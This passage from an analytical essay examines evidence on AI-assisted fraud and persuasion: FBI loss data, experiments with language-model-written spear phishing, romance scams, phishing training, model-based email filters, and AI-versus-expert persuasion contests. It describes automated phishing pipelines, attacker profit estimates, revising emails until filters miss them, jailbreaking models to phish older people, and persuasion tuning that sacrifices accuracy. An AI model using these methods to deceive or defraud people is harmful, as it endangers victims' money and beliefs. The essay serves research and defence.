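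The New York case suggests the gap is large. The alleged losses of $129 million over 20 months work out at about $77 million a year, more than twice the $30 million the FBI recorded for all AI-related business email compromise in 2025. The comparison is rough, since some victims were outside the United States and the losses may have been uneven from year to year. But if the allegations are roughly correct, many companies either did not complain to the centre or did not mention AI when they did.

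Some fraud victims do not know they are being scammed, so they are unlikely to report which software the scammers use. SecureWorld reports that an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and that 78% of them had not realised it was a scam.

The $893 million may not be the "floor" that SecureWorld calls it, because some of the labelled losses may not have depended on AI. A reference to AI is weak evidence that a loss did. Someone who put money into a bogus "AI trading" fund would probably mention AI even if the fraudsters had used none, and a scammer might use a chatbot to correct the grammar of a message that would have worked anyway. Such cases raise the total, and nobody has published an estimate of how many there are.

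The FBI's report also draws too strong a conclusion from the investment figures. It says the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap would look the same if AI had played no part in most of the frauds.

In June 2024 Hong Kong's security chief told legislators that the city had seen three deepfake video scams since 2023, The Standard reported. The question he was answering, printed in the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, cited a study that found a tenfold rise in scams involving deepfakes in a year. Both figures can be correct, because a tenfold rise may start from very few cases, and a study may count attempts to pass an identity check that never become police investigations.

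beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, a campaigning group, that the true cost of online crime in 2025 was $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so the share linked to AI is still about 4%. Scaling up the FBI figures may correct for victims who never complain, but it does not correct for people who complained without mentioning AI, or who mentioned it when it made no difference to the fraud.

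### Losses were already rising

Total losses reached a record in 2025, but the growth started too early to attribute to AI alone. The FBI's centre recorded losses of about $1 billion in 2015 and $4.2 billion in 2020.

| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
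| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and cheap voice cloning spread soon afterwards. Losses had more than doubled in the two years before the release, and they took three years, from 2022 to 2025, to double again. Percentage growth therefore slowed as the new tools became available.

That does not show that AI had no effect, because growth might have slowed even more without it. Other things were changing too. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of losses in 2025, more than half of the total, and cryptocurrency gives criminals a fast way to move money abroad. More victims may also have learned where to complain.

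The AI label has existed for only one year, so there is no trend to show how much AI has contributed to rising losses. Between 2024 and 2025, losses increased by about $4.3 billion. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million in labelled losses, and there had been no such losses in 2024, these complaints would explain only about a fifth of the increase. If AI caused more of the increase than that, the additional losses were in complaints that didn't mention AI.

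### A forecast that matched the total

In May 2024 the Deloitte Center for Financial Services predicted that generative AI could help raise fraud losses in the United States from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The centre belongs to a consulting firm that sells fraud-prevention advice to banks, so it has a commercial interest in banks taking the threat seriously.

Deloitte's starting figure of $12.3 billion is close to the FBI's total for 2023, so it is reasonable to compare the forecast with later FBI totals. Steady growth to $40 billion in 2027 would put losses at about $22 billion in 2025. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion, so the forecast was slightly too high at the halfway point. To reach $40 billion in 2027, losses would have to grow by about 38% a year in 2026 and 2027, compared with 26% in 2025.

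Deloitte's forecast is a decent forecast of total losses but poor evidence about AI. It expected growth of about 32% a year. Between 2015 and 2020, before the current generation of AI tools, the FBI's total grew by just over 30% a year. Extending that trend would have given nearly the same number without any assumptions about generative AI.

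## Phishing emails written and sent by language models

National fraud figures mix the effect of AI with everything else that changed in the same years. In phishing experiments, researchers can isolate that effect because they decide who gets which email. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to make people click a link, give away a password or send money. Most phishing is generic, with one email going to thousands of addresses. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person or a small group, which used to take time and some skill.

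Phishing exploits habits that usually serve people well. People assume that a message about their own work was sent to them for a reason. They trust a professor or a well-known company more than a stranger, and a deadline makes them act before they reconsider. Honest emails have these features too, so people can't protect themselves by distrusting every email that has them.

### GPT-4 against an expert's rules

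For an experiment in the summer of 2023, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues recruited 112 people from a university and emailed each of them one of four offers of a Starbucks gift card (*Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*).

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email found online | 19–28% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 30–44% |
| Written by people following an expert's rules | 69–79% |
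| Written by GPT-4 with help from the same rules | 43–81% |

The lower figure in each range includes everyone. The higher figure excludes people who neither clicked nor answered a follow-up message, since they may never have looked at the email. The rules, which came from team member Arun Vishwanath, explain how to make a deceptive message seem credible and relevant.

GPT-4 was clearly behind the expert, but the experiment tested only one email for each way of writing, so the gap may not hold for other emails. The expert's email, unlike GPT-4's, carried a logo and named the university, and a small change to the request was enough to make GPT-4 name the university too. The click rates are also high because the researchers had promised every participant a gift card for taking part, so participants had reason to expect an email offering one. Even so, the offer persuaded some people and made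 others suspicious.

### What parity means with 25 people per group

A year later AI seemed to have caught up. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, a 2026 journal article by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, reports an experiment with 101 people. An earlier version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), gave the same click rates. This time software also did the research. It looked up each person online, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an individual email. In 88% of cases the software found the right person and enough information.

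An ordinary phishing email got clicks from 12% of its recipients. The click rate was 54% for both an email written by human experts and the fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that people had checked and sometimes corrected. Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI performed "on par" with the experts.

The groups had only 24 to 26 members, so one extra click moves a rate by about 4 percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

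1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.20

The true rate behind each 54% could therefore plausibly lie anywhere from 34% to 74%. The uncertainty about the difference between two such groups is larger, about 28 points either way, so the AI emails could be much worse than the expert's or much better. To have a good chance of detecting a 10-point gap, the researchers would have needed nearly 400 people in each group. "On par" can only mean that they found no very large gap. The 42-point lead over the ordinary email, however, is too big to be chance.

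The AI emails also referred to each recipient's own work, while the "human expert" email was not tailored. The research team wrote that email themselves and sent the same text to all 24 people in the group, inviting them to join a research project broad enough to suit any field. When participants explained their reactions, about 40% of those in the AI groups mentioned the personal details as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group. The AI emails tied with the expert email, but the experts might have done better if they had tailored theirs.

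The expert result is fragile because a formatting mistake in 11 of the emails made the link run on through the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. The difference may well be due to chance, but without the faulty emails the expert click rate would have been 38%.

The gap of 35 points or more between the click rates for AI and expert emails closed between the 2023 and 2024 experiments, but differences between the experiments may explain some of the change. The offer went from a gift card to a research opportunity, recipients got individual AI emails instead of a shared one, and the click rate for the experts' emails fell from at least 69% to 54%.

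### Personalised emails to a whole university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) had a far larger sample and a fairer human comparison. The experiment was part of the regular phishing exercises at TU Braunschweig, a German university, with 7,741 employees on the list. About half had public information linked to their email address. Small, freely available language models personalised emails for most of these people. For another 100, a researcher with expertise in phishing wrote personal emails from the same kind of information, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else got a generic email, written either by a person or by GPT-4o.

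The personalised AI emails drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients and the generic ones from 3.9%. The paper's claim that personalisation almost tripled the click rate overstates the effect, because everyone who got a personalised email had a public profile, while most people who got a generic one did not. People without a profile clicked less, perhaps because some of their accounts were inactive. The table separates people with a profile from those without. It counts clicks per email delivered, so its first rate is slightly higher than the paper's 10.0%, which is a share of all emails sent.

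| Recipients | Email | Delivered | Clicked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public profile | Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Public profile | Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Public profile | Generic | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| No public profile | Generic | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |

Among people with a profile, the personalised AI emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic ones. Because the generic group is small, the true ratio could be between about 1.2 and 2.5.

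Click rates rose with personalisation, which also changed the emails' topic and apparent sender. Better writing does not explain the increase, since generic emails had a click rate across all recipients of 3.7% when GPT-4o wrote them and 4.1% when a person did. The human expert personalised emails much better than the models did. Even allowing for a sample of 99, the expert's true click rate is unlikely to be below 16%.

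This is fairly good evidence that an AI system can get past many people's defences while being much less skilled than a human attacker. The models were small even for their time, yet one in ten employees clicked. But the employees' defences were already weak, since a password-reset template written without AI got one in 25 to click. The models increased clicks moderately, and they were cheap enough to write individually to thousands of people.

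More information about a person did not make the AI emails more effective. The click rate was over 12% for people with small or medium profiles and 6.3% for those with the largest. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details. People with large profiles might also be warier, but 10 out of 183 of them clicked on generic emails, the same as among people with small profiles, although these counts are low.

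There is no good reason to treat the human expert's 24% as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, as Czybik and colleagues do. The expert had two minutes to write each email, and a stronger model might do better.

### Why one study found 54% and the other 10%

Part of the gap between the studies must come from the participants and the setting, because the ordinary phishing email also succeeded about three times as often in the Heiding experiment (12% against roughly 4%). Heiding's participants had volunteered, told the researchers what they worked on and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so they expected emails about their field.

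The Braunschweig employees had not volunteered. A week before the first phishing email, they received a warning about the exercise, links to training material and instructions to delete anything suspicious. The group included administrators and technicians as well as researchers, and some were probably on holiday.

The emails also differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was considerably better at writing than the small models that Czybik and colleagues ran on their own hardware. In a small side trial, they found that ChatGPT produced better profiles of people than those models did. No experiment has sent both kinds of email to the same people, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap each factor explains.

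Neither rate is a forecast for an ordinary inbox. The Braunschweig figure is probably closer for staff at an organisation that runs regular phishing exercises, but the researchers had arranged for the spam filter to let their emails through. This may have made less difference than it seems, because the university's filters flagged only 1 email in 3,949 when the researchers tested the attacks against them.

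### What an attack costs

Personalising about 4,000 emails in Braunschweig cost roughly $120, mostly for computing. That is 3 cents per email and about 29 cents per click. The human expert needed seven minutes per email, which comes to 26 cents per email and $1.08 per click at $2.25 an hour, the world-average wage that Heiding and colleagues use. The expert's emails were more than twice as effective, but each click cost nearly four times as much. At American wages, each click would have cost almost $17.

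Heiding and colleagues go further and estimate the attacker's profit:

profit per email = payoff × click rate × share of clicks that pay − cost of time − other costs

They take an industry average of $136 as the payoff. In their middle estimate, 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment. For a fully automated email, with one minute of the attacker's time at the world-average wage, this gives:

$136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 − $0.04 − $0.05 ≈ $1.63

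At 60 emails an hour, the attacker makes about $98.

| Method | Time per email | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 15 minutes | −$0.80 |
| Human expert | 30 minutes | $1.20 |
| Fully automated AI | 1 minute | $98.00 |
| AI with human help | 4.4 minutes | $39.70 |

The journal article's main finding is that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Almost all of this gain comes from saving time, since an email written by a human expert brings in about as much money as an automated one. Having a person check the automated emails lowers the hourly profit, because each check takes minutes and barely improves the click rate.

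The comparison is unfair to the human expert, however, because it combines the time needed to write individual emails with the click rate of a shared one. Heiding and colleagues count 30 minutes of work for every expert email, but in the experiment one email went to the whole group of 24. That is 75 seconds per person. At that rate, the expert would make about $80 an hour, not far below the machine's figure. An expert who spent half an hour on each person might get more than 54% of them to click.

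Similarly, the table counts 15 minutes for each copy of an ordinary phishing email, whereas the team's analysis of the 2023 experiment counted 15 minutes for the whole batch of 112. That is why ordinary phishing appears to lose money, even though some people make a living from it.

Automation has a clearer advantage when the targets are many and varied, because one email will not suit them all. An attacker would still have to recover the cost of building the software. Heiding and colleagues put that cost at about $16,000 and, on their middle assumptions, estimate that recovering it would take roughly 9,900 targets.

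### From a click to a loss

In these email experiments, a click opened a harmless page, so the researchers could not observe how many people would have entered a password or paid. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of that share, so they used the share of marketing clicks that lead to a sale, which ranges from 0.6% to 7.9% depending on the industry. For 1,000 automated emails with 538 clicks, that would mean between 3 and 43 victims. The uncertainty about what happens after a click is much larger than any difference between AI and human writers in their experiment.

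Marketing may be a poor guide to the share of people who pay after clicking, and could put it too high or too low. Someone who believes a false email may be easy to fool again on the next page, or may notice the fraud when a form asks for a password. The share who pay could also depend on the email. If personal details mainly attract curious people who back out later, clicks will rise faster than losses. The $136 payoff is also an average, and a single fraud against a company can bring in millions.

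The word "compromised" can obscure this gap. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) uses it for older volunteers who clicked a link. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 people from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and 12 people clicked. That is 11% of the people but only 4.5% of the emails, and the 4.5% is close to the rate for generic emails in Braunschweig.

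The experiment included no human-written emails and no younger participants, so it cannot show that AI made the emails more effective or that age made people more vulnerable. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. One who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers about a recent real scam that failed only because the bank declined the transaction. A bank, or a login that requires a second check beyond the password, can prevent the loss after someone has made the mistake.

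### Romance scams

In a romance scam, a scammer befriends or courts someone over weeks of messages, then steers them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, many of whom had survived human trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and won their trust, and senior specialists then took over to get the money.

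Gressel and colleagues asked 34 of the insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards. All reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages, improve their tone or draft replies. None described a fully automated scam. The main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models. Forced labour also costs less than the human labour priced in Heiding's table.

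To test whether AI could build trust on its own, the researchers ran an experiment with 22 people. For a week, each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day exchanging WhatsApp messages with each of two partners, a person and an AI agent. The participants thought both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Participants also gave the AI higher trust scores and sent it most of their messages.

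The difference in trust is statistically solid for such a small group, but the difference in installations is less so. Its strength depends on how many people agreed to both requests. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, but if nobody agreed to both, it would do so about 18% of the time. The requests also differed in that the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app. Ten of the 32 people who started the experiment dropped out before the end.

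The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not skilled scammers, and they chatted between other tasks as part of their ordinary work. An AI that is always attentive has an obvious advantage over them. One participant called the AI's companionship "almost addictive". Another suspected their partner of using AI, asked, and believed the denial. The result suggests that AI can outdo a novice at winning trust, but it is little evidence of how AI compares with skilled scammers, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Real scams also last for months, and their targets have not agreed to chat every day.

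### Training people to spot phishing

Many organisations respond to phishing by training their staff, but one large trial found little benefit. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes ten simulated phishing campaigns sent to more than 19,500 UC San Diego Health employees over eight months. Employees who had recently completed their annual security training were not significantly less likely to fall for the emails. The trial also randomly assigned employees to different forms of training linked to the simulated emails. *Phishing Training Falls Short*, by Witts, puts the overall benefit at a 1.7% reduction in phishing rates.

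One reason is that most employees barely looked at the material. HR Dive reports that about 75% spent a minute or less on it, and a third closed the page without engaging.

Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least one bad link, according to SC Magazine UK's *Research*. That sounds like a very gullible workforce, but a low click rate adds up when the emails keep coming. If everyone had the same 8% chance of clicking each time, ten emails would catch more than half of them:

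1 − (1 − 0.08)¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

An attacker who can afford ten different attempts per person does not need a very good one.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports more encouraging results from a year of sending employees simulated phishing emails, with immediate feedback when they made a mistake. The share who fell for the emails dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. The paper attributes a 52% reduction within six to eight months to the training. Some of the fall may have other causes, such as employees being away when emails arrived, and the paper notes that the study's design could not rule them all out. At least 35.5% of employees still fell for an email at some point.

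The type of training may matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which 355 university students and staff learned either a set of rules for spotting phishing or a mindfulness technique. Those who learned mindfulness were less susceptible to phishing than those who learned the rules and those who had no training. This would make sense if people fall for phishing because they act automatically rather than because they don't know the rules.

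Training on familiar templates may also fail to prepare people for personalised emails. Earlier exercises in Braunschweig had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, the generic emails had a click rate of about 4%, perhaps because staff had learned from the earlier exercises, but the personalised AI emails had a rate of 10%. The comparison is weak evidence because the exercises used different emails and partly different staff.

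### Language models as email filters

The models that write phishing emails can also detect them without fatigue, but their accuracy depends on the question they are given. In the 2023 experiment, Heiding and colleagues tested an early version of Claude on various emails, only four of which were written by GPT-4. When they asked what the emails were for, Claude recognised the malicious purpose of one of those four. When they asked how suspicious the emails were, it flagged all four. People also miss more fakes when nobody has told them to look for one.

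For the 2024 experiment, Heiding and colleagues tested two newer models on 381 emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails the team had sent to participants.

Claude's record looks better than it is, because only 18 of the emails were legitimate. A filter that wrongly flags up to 15% of legitimate emails could still make no mistakes on a sample that small. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of all emails are phishing. At that rate, 10,000 emails would include 100 phishing emails, and the filter would catch 97 of them. Wrongly flagging 1% of the legitimate emails would produce 99 false alarms, which an office could tolerate, but flagging 15% would produce nearly 1,500.

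The phishing emails were not very varied either, because the team's own software had produced 301 of the 363 using the same instructions. Claude caught all of those but only 81% of the 53 ordinary phishing emails from public archives and a researcher's inbox. It often cited the sender's address as suspicious, a clue that would be missing if a criminal had taken over a colleague's real account. Heiding and Lermen also point out that attackers can use the same models to test and revise an email until they no longer flag it.

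Checking an email with one of the 2025 models costs less than a cent, which is cheaper than writing a personalised phishing email. But the defender has to check every email, not only the phishing ones. If 1% of emails are phishing, the defender spends between 34 and 89 cents for each phishing email that arrives, and the attacker spends about 5 cents. Heiding and colleagues' middle estimate is that an AI phishing email costs its recipient $1.72 on average, which would make the filter worth buying. Their lowest estimate is 44 cents, at which only the cheapest filter would pay for itself.

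## AI against expert human persuaders

The phishing experiments tested human experts on too small a scale to compare them precisely with AI. Experiments on political persuasion have involved thousands of people, and in the latest, some of the world's best debaters competed with AI for cash prizes. These contests allow a much more precise comparison between AI and a skilled human attacker, although changing someone's mind about a policy does no harm in itself.

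### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the position again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

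A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved attitudes by 6.1 percentage points (pp), and a conversation with the same model moved them about 3 points more than the message did.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 pp. By comparison, two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which OpenAI had refined in different ways, were 3.5 pp apart. Giving a model information about the participant's views or background added only 0.4 pp, whereas personal details seemed to help a good deal in the phishing experiments. Unlike a political argument, a phishing email has to convince the reader that it was meant for them.

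Instructions made more difference. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences and listens without judging. The most effective strategy was to provide facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.34 pp when the model simply had orders to be as persuasive as possible:

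10.60 ÷ 8.34 ≈ 1.27

That is a gain of 27%. Further training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%. The most successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. With this method, Llama 3.1-8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

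These experiments are some of the best evidence that a model's skill at persuasion can exceed its general competence. Llama 3.1-8B is a poor substitute for a professional at most work, and the extra training didn't change that. But the experiments included no human persuaders, so they can't show whether any of the models was as skilled as a human attacker.

The more persuasive settings were often less accurate. Software checked 466,769 of the models' claims against the web and rated 81% accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining all the most persuasive settings would produce an effect of 15.9 percentage points, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

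The researchers tested whether the models persuaded people by making things up. They told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. They lean towards thinking that errors are a by-product of producing so many claims. The test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### How the contests worked

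*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, revised November 2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders, who were missing from earlier work. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research, and paid them about £12 an hour.

In the first three experiments, each participant answered three questions about a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then paired the participant with an AI system or a human persuader for a typed conversation, without revealing which. The two sides took turns, and the participant could leave after the second turn. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, the participant answered the same three questions again.

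Some participants instead had a control chat, in which ChatGPT-4o talked about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups:

effect = average attitude after a persuasive chat − average attitude after a control chat

For example, if people who started at 50 ended at 64 after talking to a persuader and at 51 after a control chat, the effect would be 13 pp. Subtracting the control result removes changes that come from chatting online or answering the same question twice. The actual analysis also adjusted for people's starting attitudes and the policy they discussed.

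The researchers first recruited 132 ordinary people to compete against AI, paying them £12 an hour and a £10 bonus if they finished in the top tenth. To find stronger persuaders, they held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people tried to persuade 2,634 others, then invited roughly the best tenth to compete as well.

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. For the experiments, they chose the ten policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively. They had three weeks' notice, and each did about eight hours of paid research. The best debaters and tournament winners could earn prizes of up to £1,000, plus a per-conversation bonus based on how their effect compared with AI's.

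Finally, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

Their opponents were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to use the facts-and-evidence strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
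| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

AI was more persuasive than every group, by statistically significant margins. Its lead over the elite debaters was larger than the debaters' 3.6 percentage point lead over ordinary people. AI also led on all ten policies.

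No individual seems to have matched AI either. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 pp, 4 points below AI's. The estimation method pulls each person's score towards the group average, so it could underestimate an exceptional persuader. But without that adjustment, only 3 of 318 scores were significantly higher than AI's, and chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as AI. In typed political conversation, AI is already superhuman in the sense of Altman's prediction, at least compared with the people who took part.

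It is less clear whether elite debaters were the right experts to test. Competitive debaters normally speak aloud to judges, who reward them for beating an opponent. Persuading a stranger in a chat window is a different task, and the analysis detected no differences in ability among the elite debaters. If champions do no better than semi-finalists, the task may not depend on the skills that distinguish them in debate.

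### What coaching achieved

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their old conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's view, and check what the AI would have written at any point.

The debaters learned to write more like the AI. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

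Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that coaching narrowed the gap with AI from 6.0 to 4.1 pp. The 6.0 pp figure comes from an analysis that estimated AI's effect separately in each experiment. If the starting point is instead the 4.6 pp in the table, the gap hardly changed.

### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can move a slider without meaning much by it. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from the same fundraising firm, which had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

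People who talked to AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than people who had a control chat, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group. AI raised about three times as much extra money. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but AI's lead of 14.7 pence is well supported. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

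This is the closest the experiments come to fraud, because a stranger asked for money and got it. But the participants were donating a small bonus the researchers had just given them, and the charity was real. An AI that persuades someone to give an extra 15 pence may have no such advantage when it asks for their savings. The canvassers also had to type, although canvassing is mostly done by speaking.

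### Slowing the AI down

The AI's average message was 294 words long and arrived in less than a second, while the elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test how much length and speed mattered, the researchers made the AI write messages of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them.

Language models don't follow word limits exactly, so the researchers set a new target each day:

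next target = (debaters' average − share of chats completed × AI's average so far) ÷ share of chats remaining

Suppose the AI had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. To finish with an average of 51, it would need a target of 45 for the rest:

(51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45

The final average was 55 words. At this length and speed, AI's effect fell by 4.2 pp, which left it tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 pp, plus or minus about 1.7 pp.

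Hackenburg and colleagues take this as evidence that AI's lead comes from the amount it can write. That seems right, but the tie is still impressive. Without its speed advantage, AI matched some of the best debaters in the world after they had spent hours learning from it. It was already as skilled as a human attacker before its speed put it ahead.

### Counting the claims

The researchers think the number of checkable claims, meaning statements someone could look up, matters most. AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Slowing the AI down lowered participants' ratings most for how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Ratings of how well it understood them fell about half as much.

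Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%. If people gave weight only to true claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

With only 13 averages, however, the difference between 0.89 and 0.75 is only suggestive. Groups that made more claims also made more accurate ones, so the two are hard to separate. The researchers also didn't randomly vary the number of claims on its own. Slowing the AI changed the number of claims along with the length and timing of its messages.

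The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they made only four or five per conversation. If the counts are comparable, the slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them. People may choose their claims better, or make up for having fewer in some other way.

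In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, an earlier study, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering people towards an answer in a quiz. They suggested a different explanation, that the model did better because it sounded more certain. Confidence doesn't explain the results against the debaters, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders there.

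### Can people tell when a persuader is wrong?

Participants in the 2026 contests were very bad at noticing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

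This supports the view that AI wins by exploiting a human weakness, because it makes claims faster than people can check them. Nobody can look up 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation. Most people will check none, and they may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

Experiments with false beliefs have had similar results. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference between these effects could be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracies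 as stronger than those against, but rated the AI as about equally unbiased in both cases.

Truth did have one advantage, in that arguments against a conspiracy theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

In one experiment, people trusted an unreliable AI adviser less than a reliable one only when they were told the correct answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants difficult questions about science, logic and probability, and let them discuss five with an AI adviser. The adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that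 feedback, the unreliable adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, with no clear difference between the two.

### The case that AI is simply better informed

Alternatively, people may be behaving sensibly. Someone who hears a lot of relevant evidence for a policy ought to favour it more. On this reading, AI is more persuasive because it can draw on more information than any debater about most subjects and find the relevant fact at once, just as a well-prepared expert is more persuasive than a badly prepared one.

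*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides the best support for this view. The study removed one feature at a time from AI conversations with people who already believed a conspiracy theory. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling the AI to inform people rather than persuade them made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate.

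Speed and volume also mattered less than the exploitation reading would suggest. Shorter replies halved the AI's total output from 1,226 to 588 words and cut the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation, but belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than before. The 2025 study of political persuasion had found that each additional claim went with a gain of about 0.30 pp. At that rate, the shorter replies should have cost the AI about 2.6 points:

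(26.2 − 17.7) × 0.30 ≈ 2.6

The results make a loss of more than about 1.5 points unlikely. A few good facts may be enough to challenge a conspiracy theory, and adding more may help little. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, even though people could read it at their own pace.

The contest with the debaters offers another argument against the idea that AI wins by exploiting a human weakness. The experiment gives no sign that participants were better at catching false claims from human persuaders than from AI. If this weakness helps both sides equally, it cannot explain AI's lead. But AI may benefit more from it, because it can make many more claims in the same time.

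### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The two readings agree that people respond to evidence. They disagree about what would happen if people could check it.

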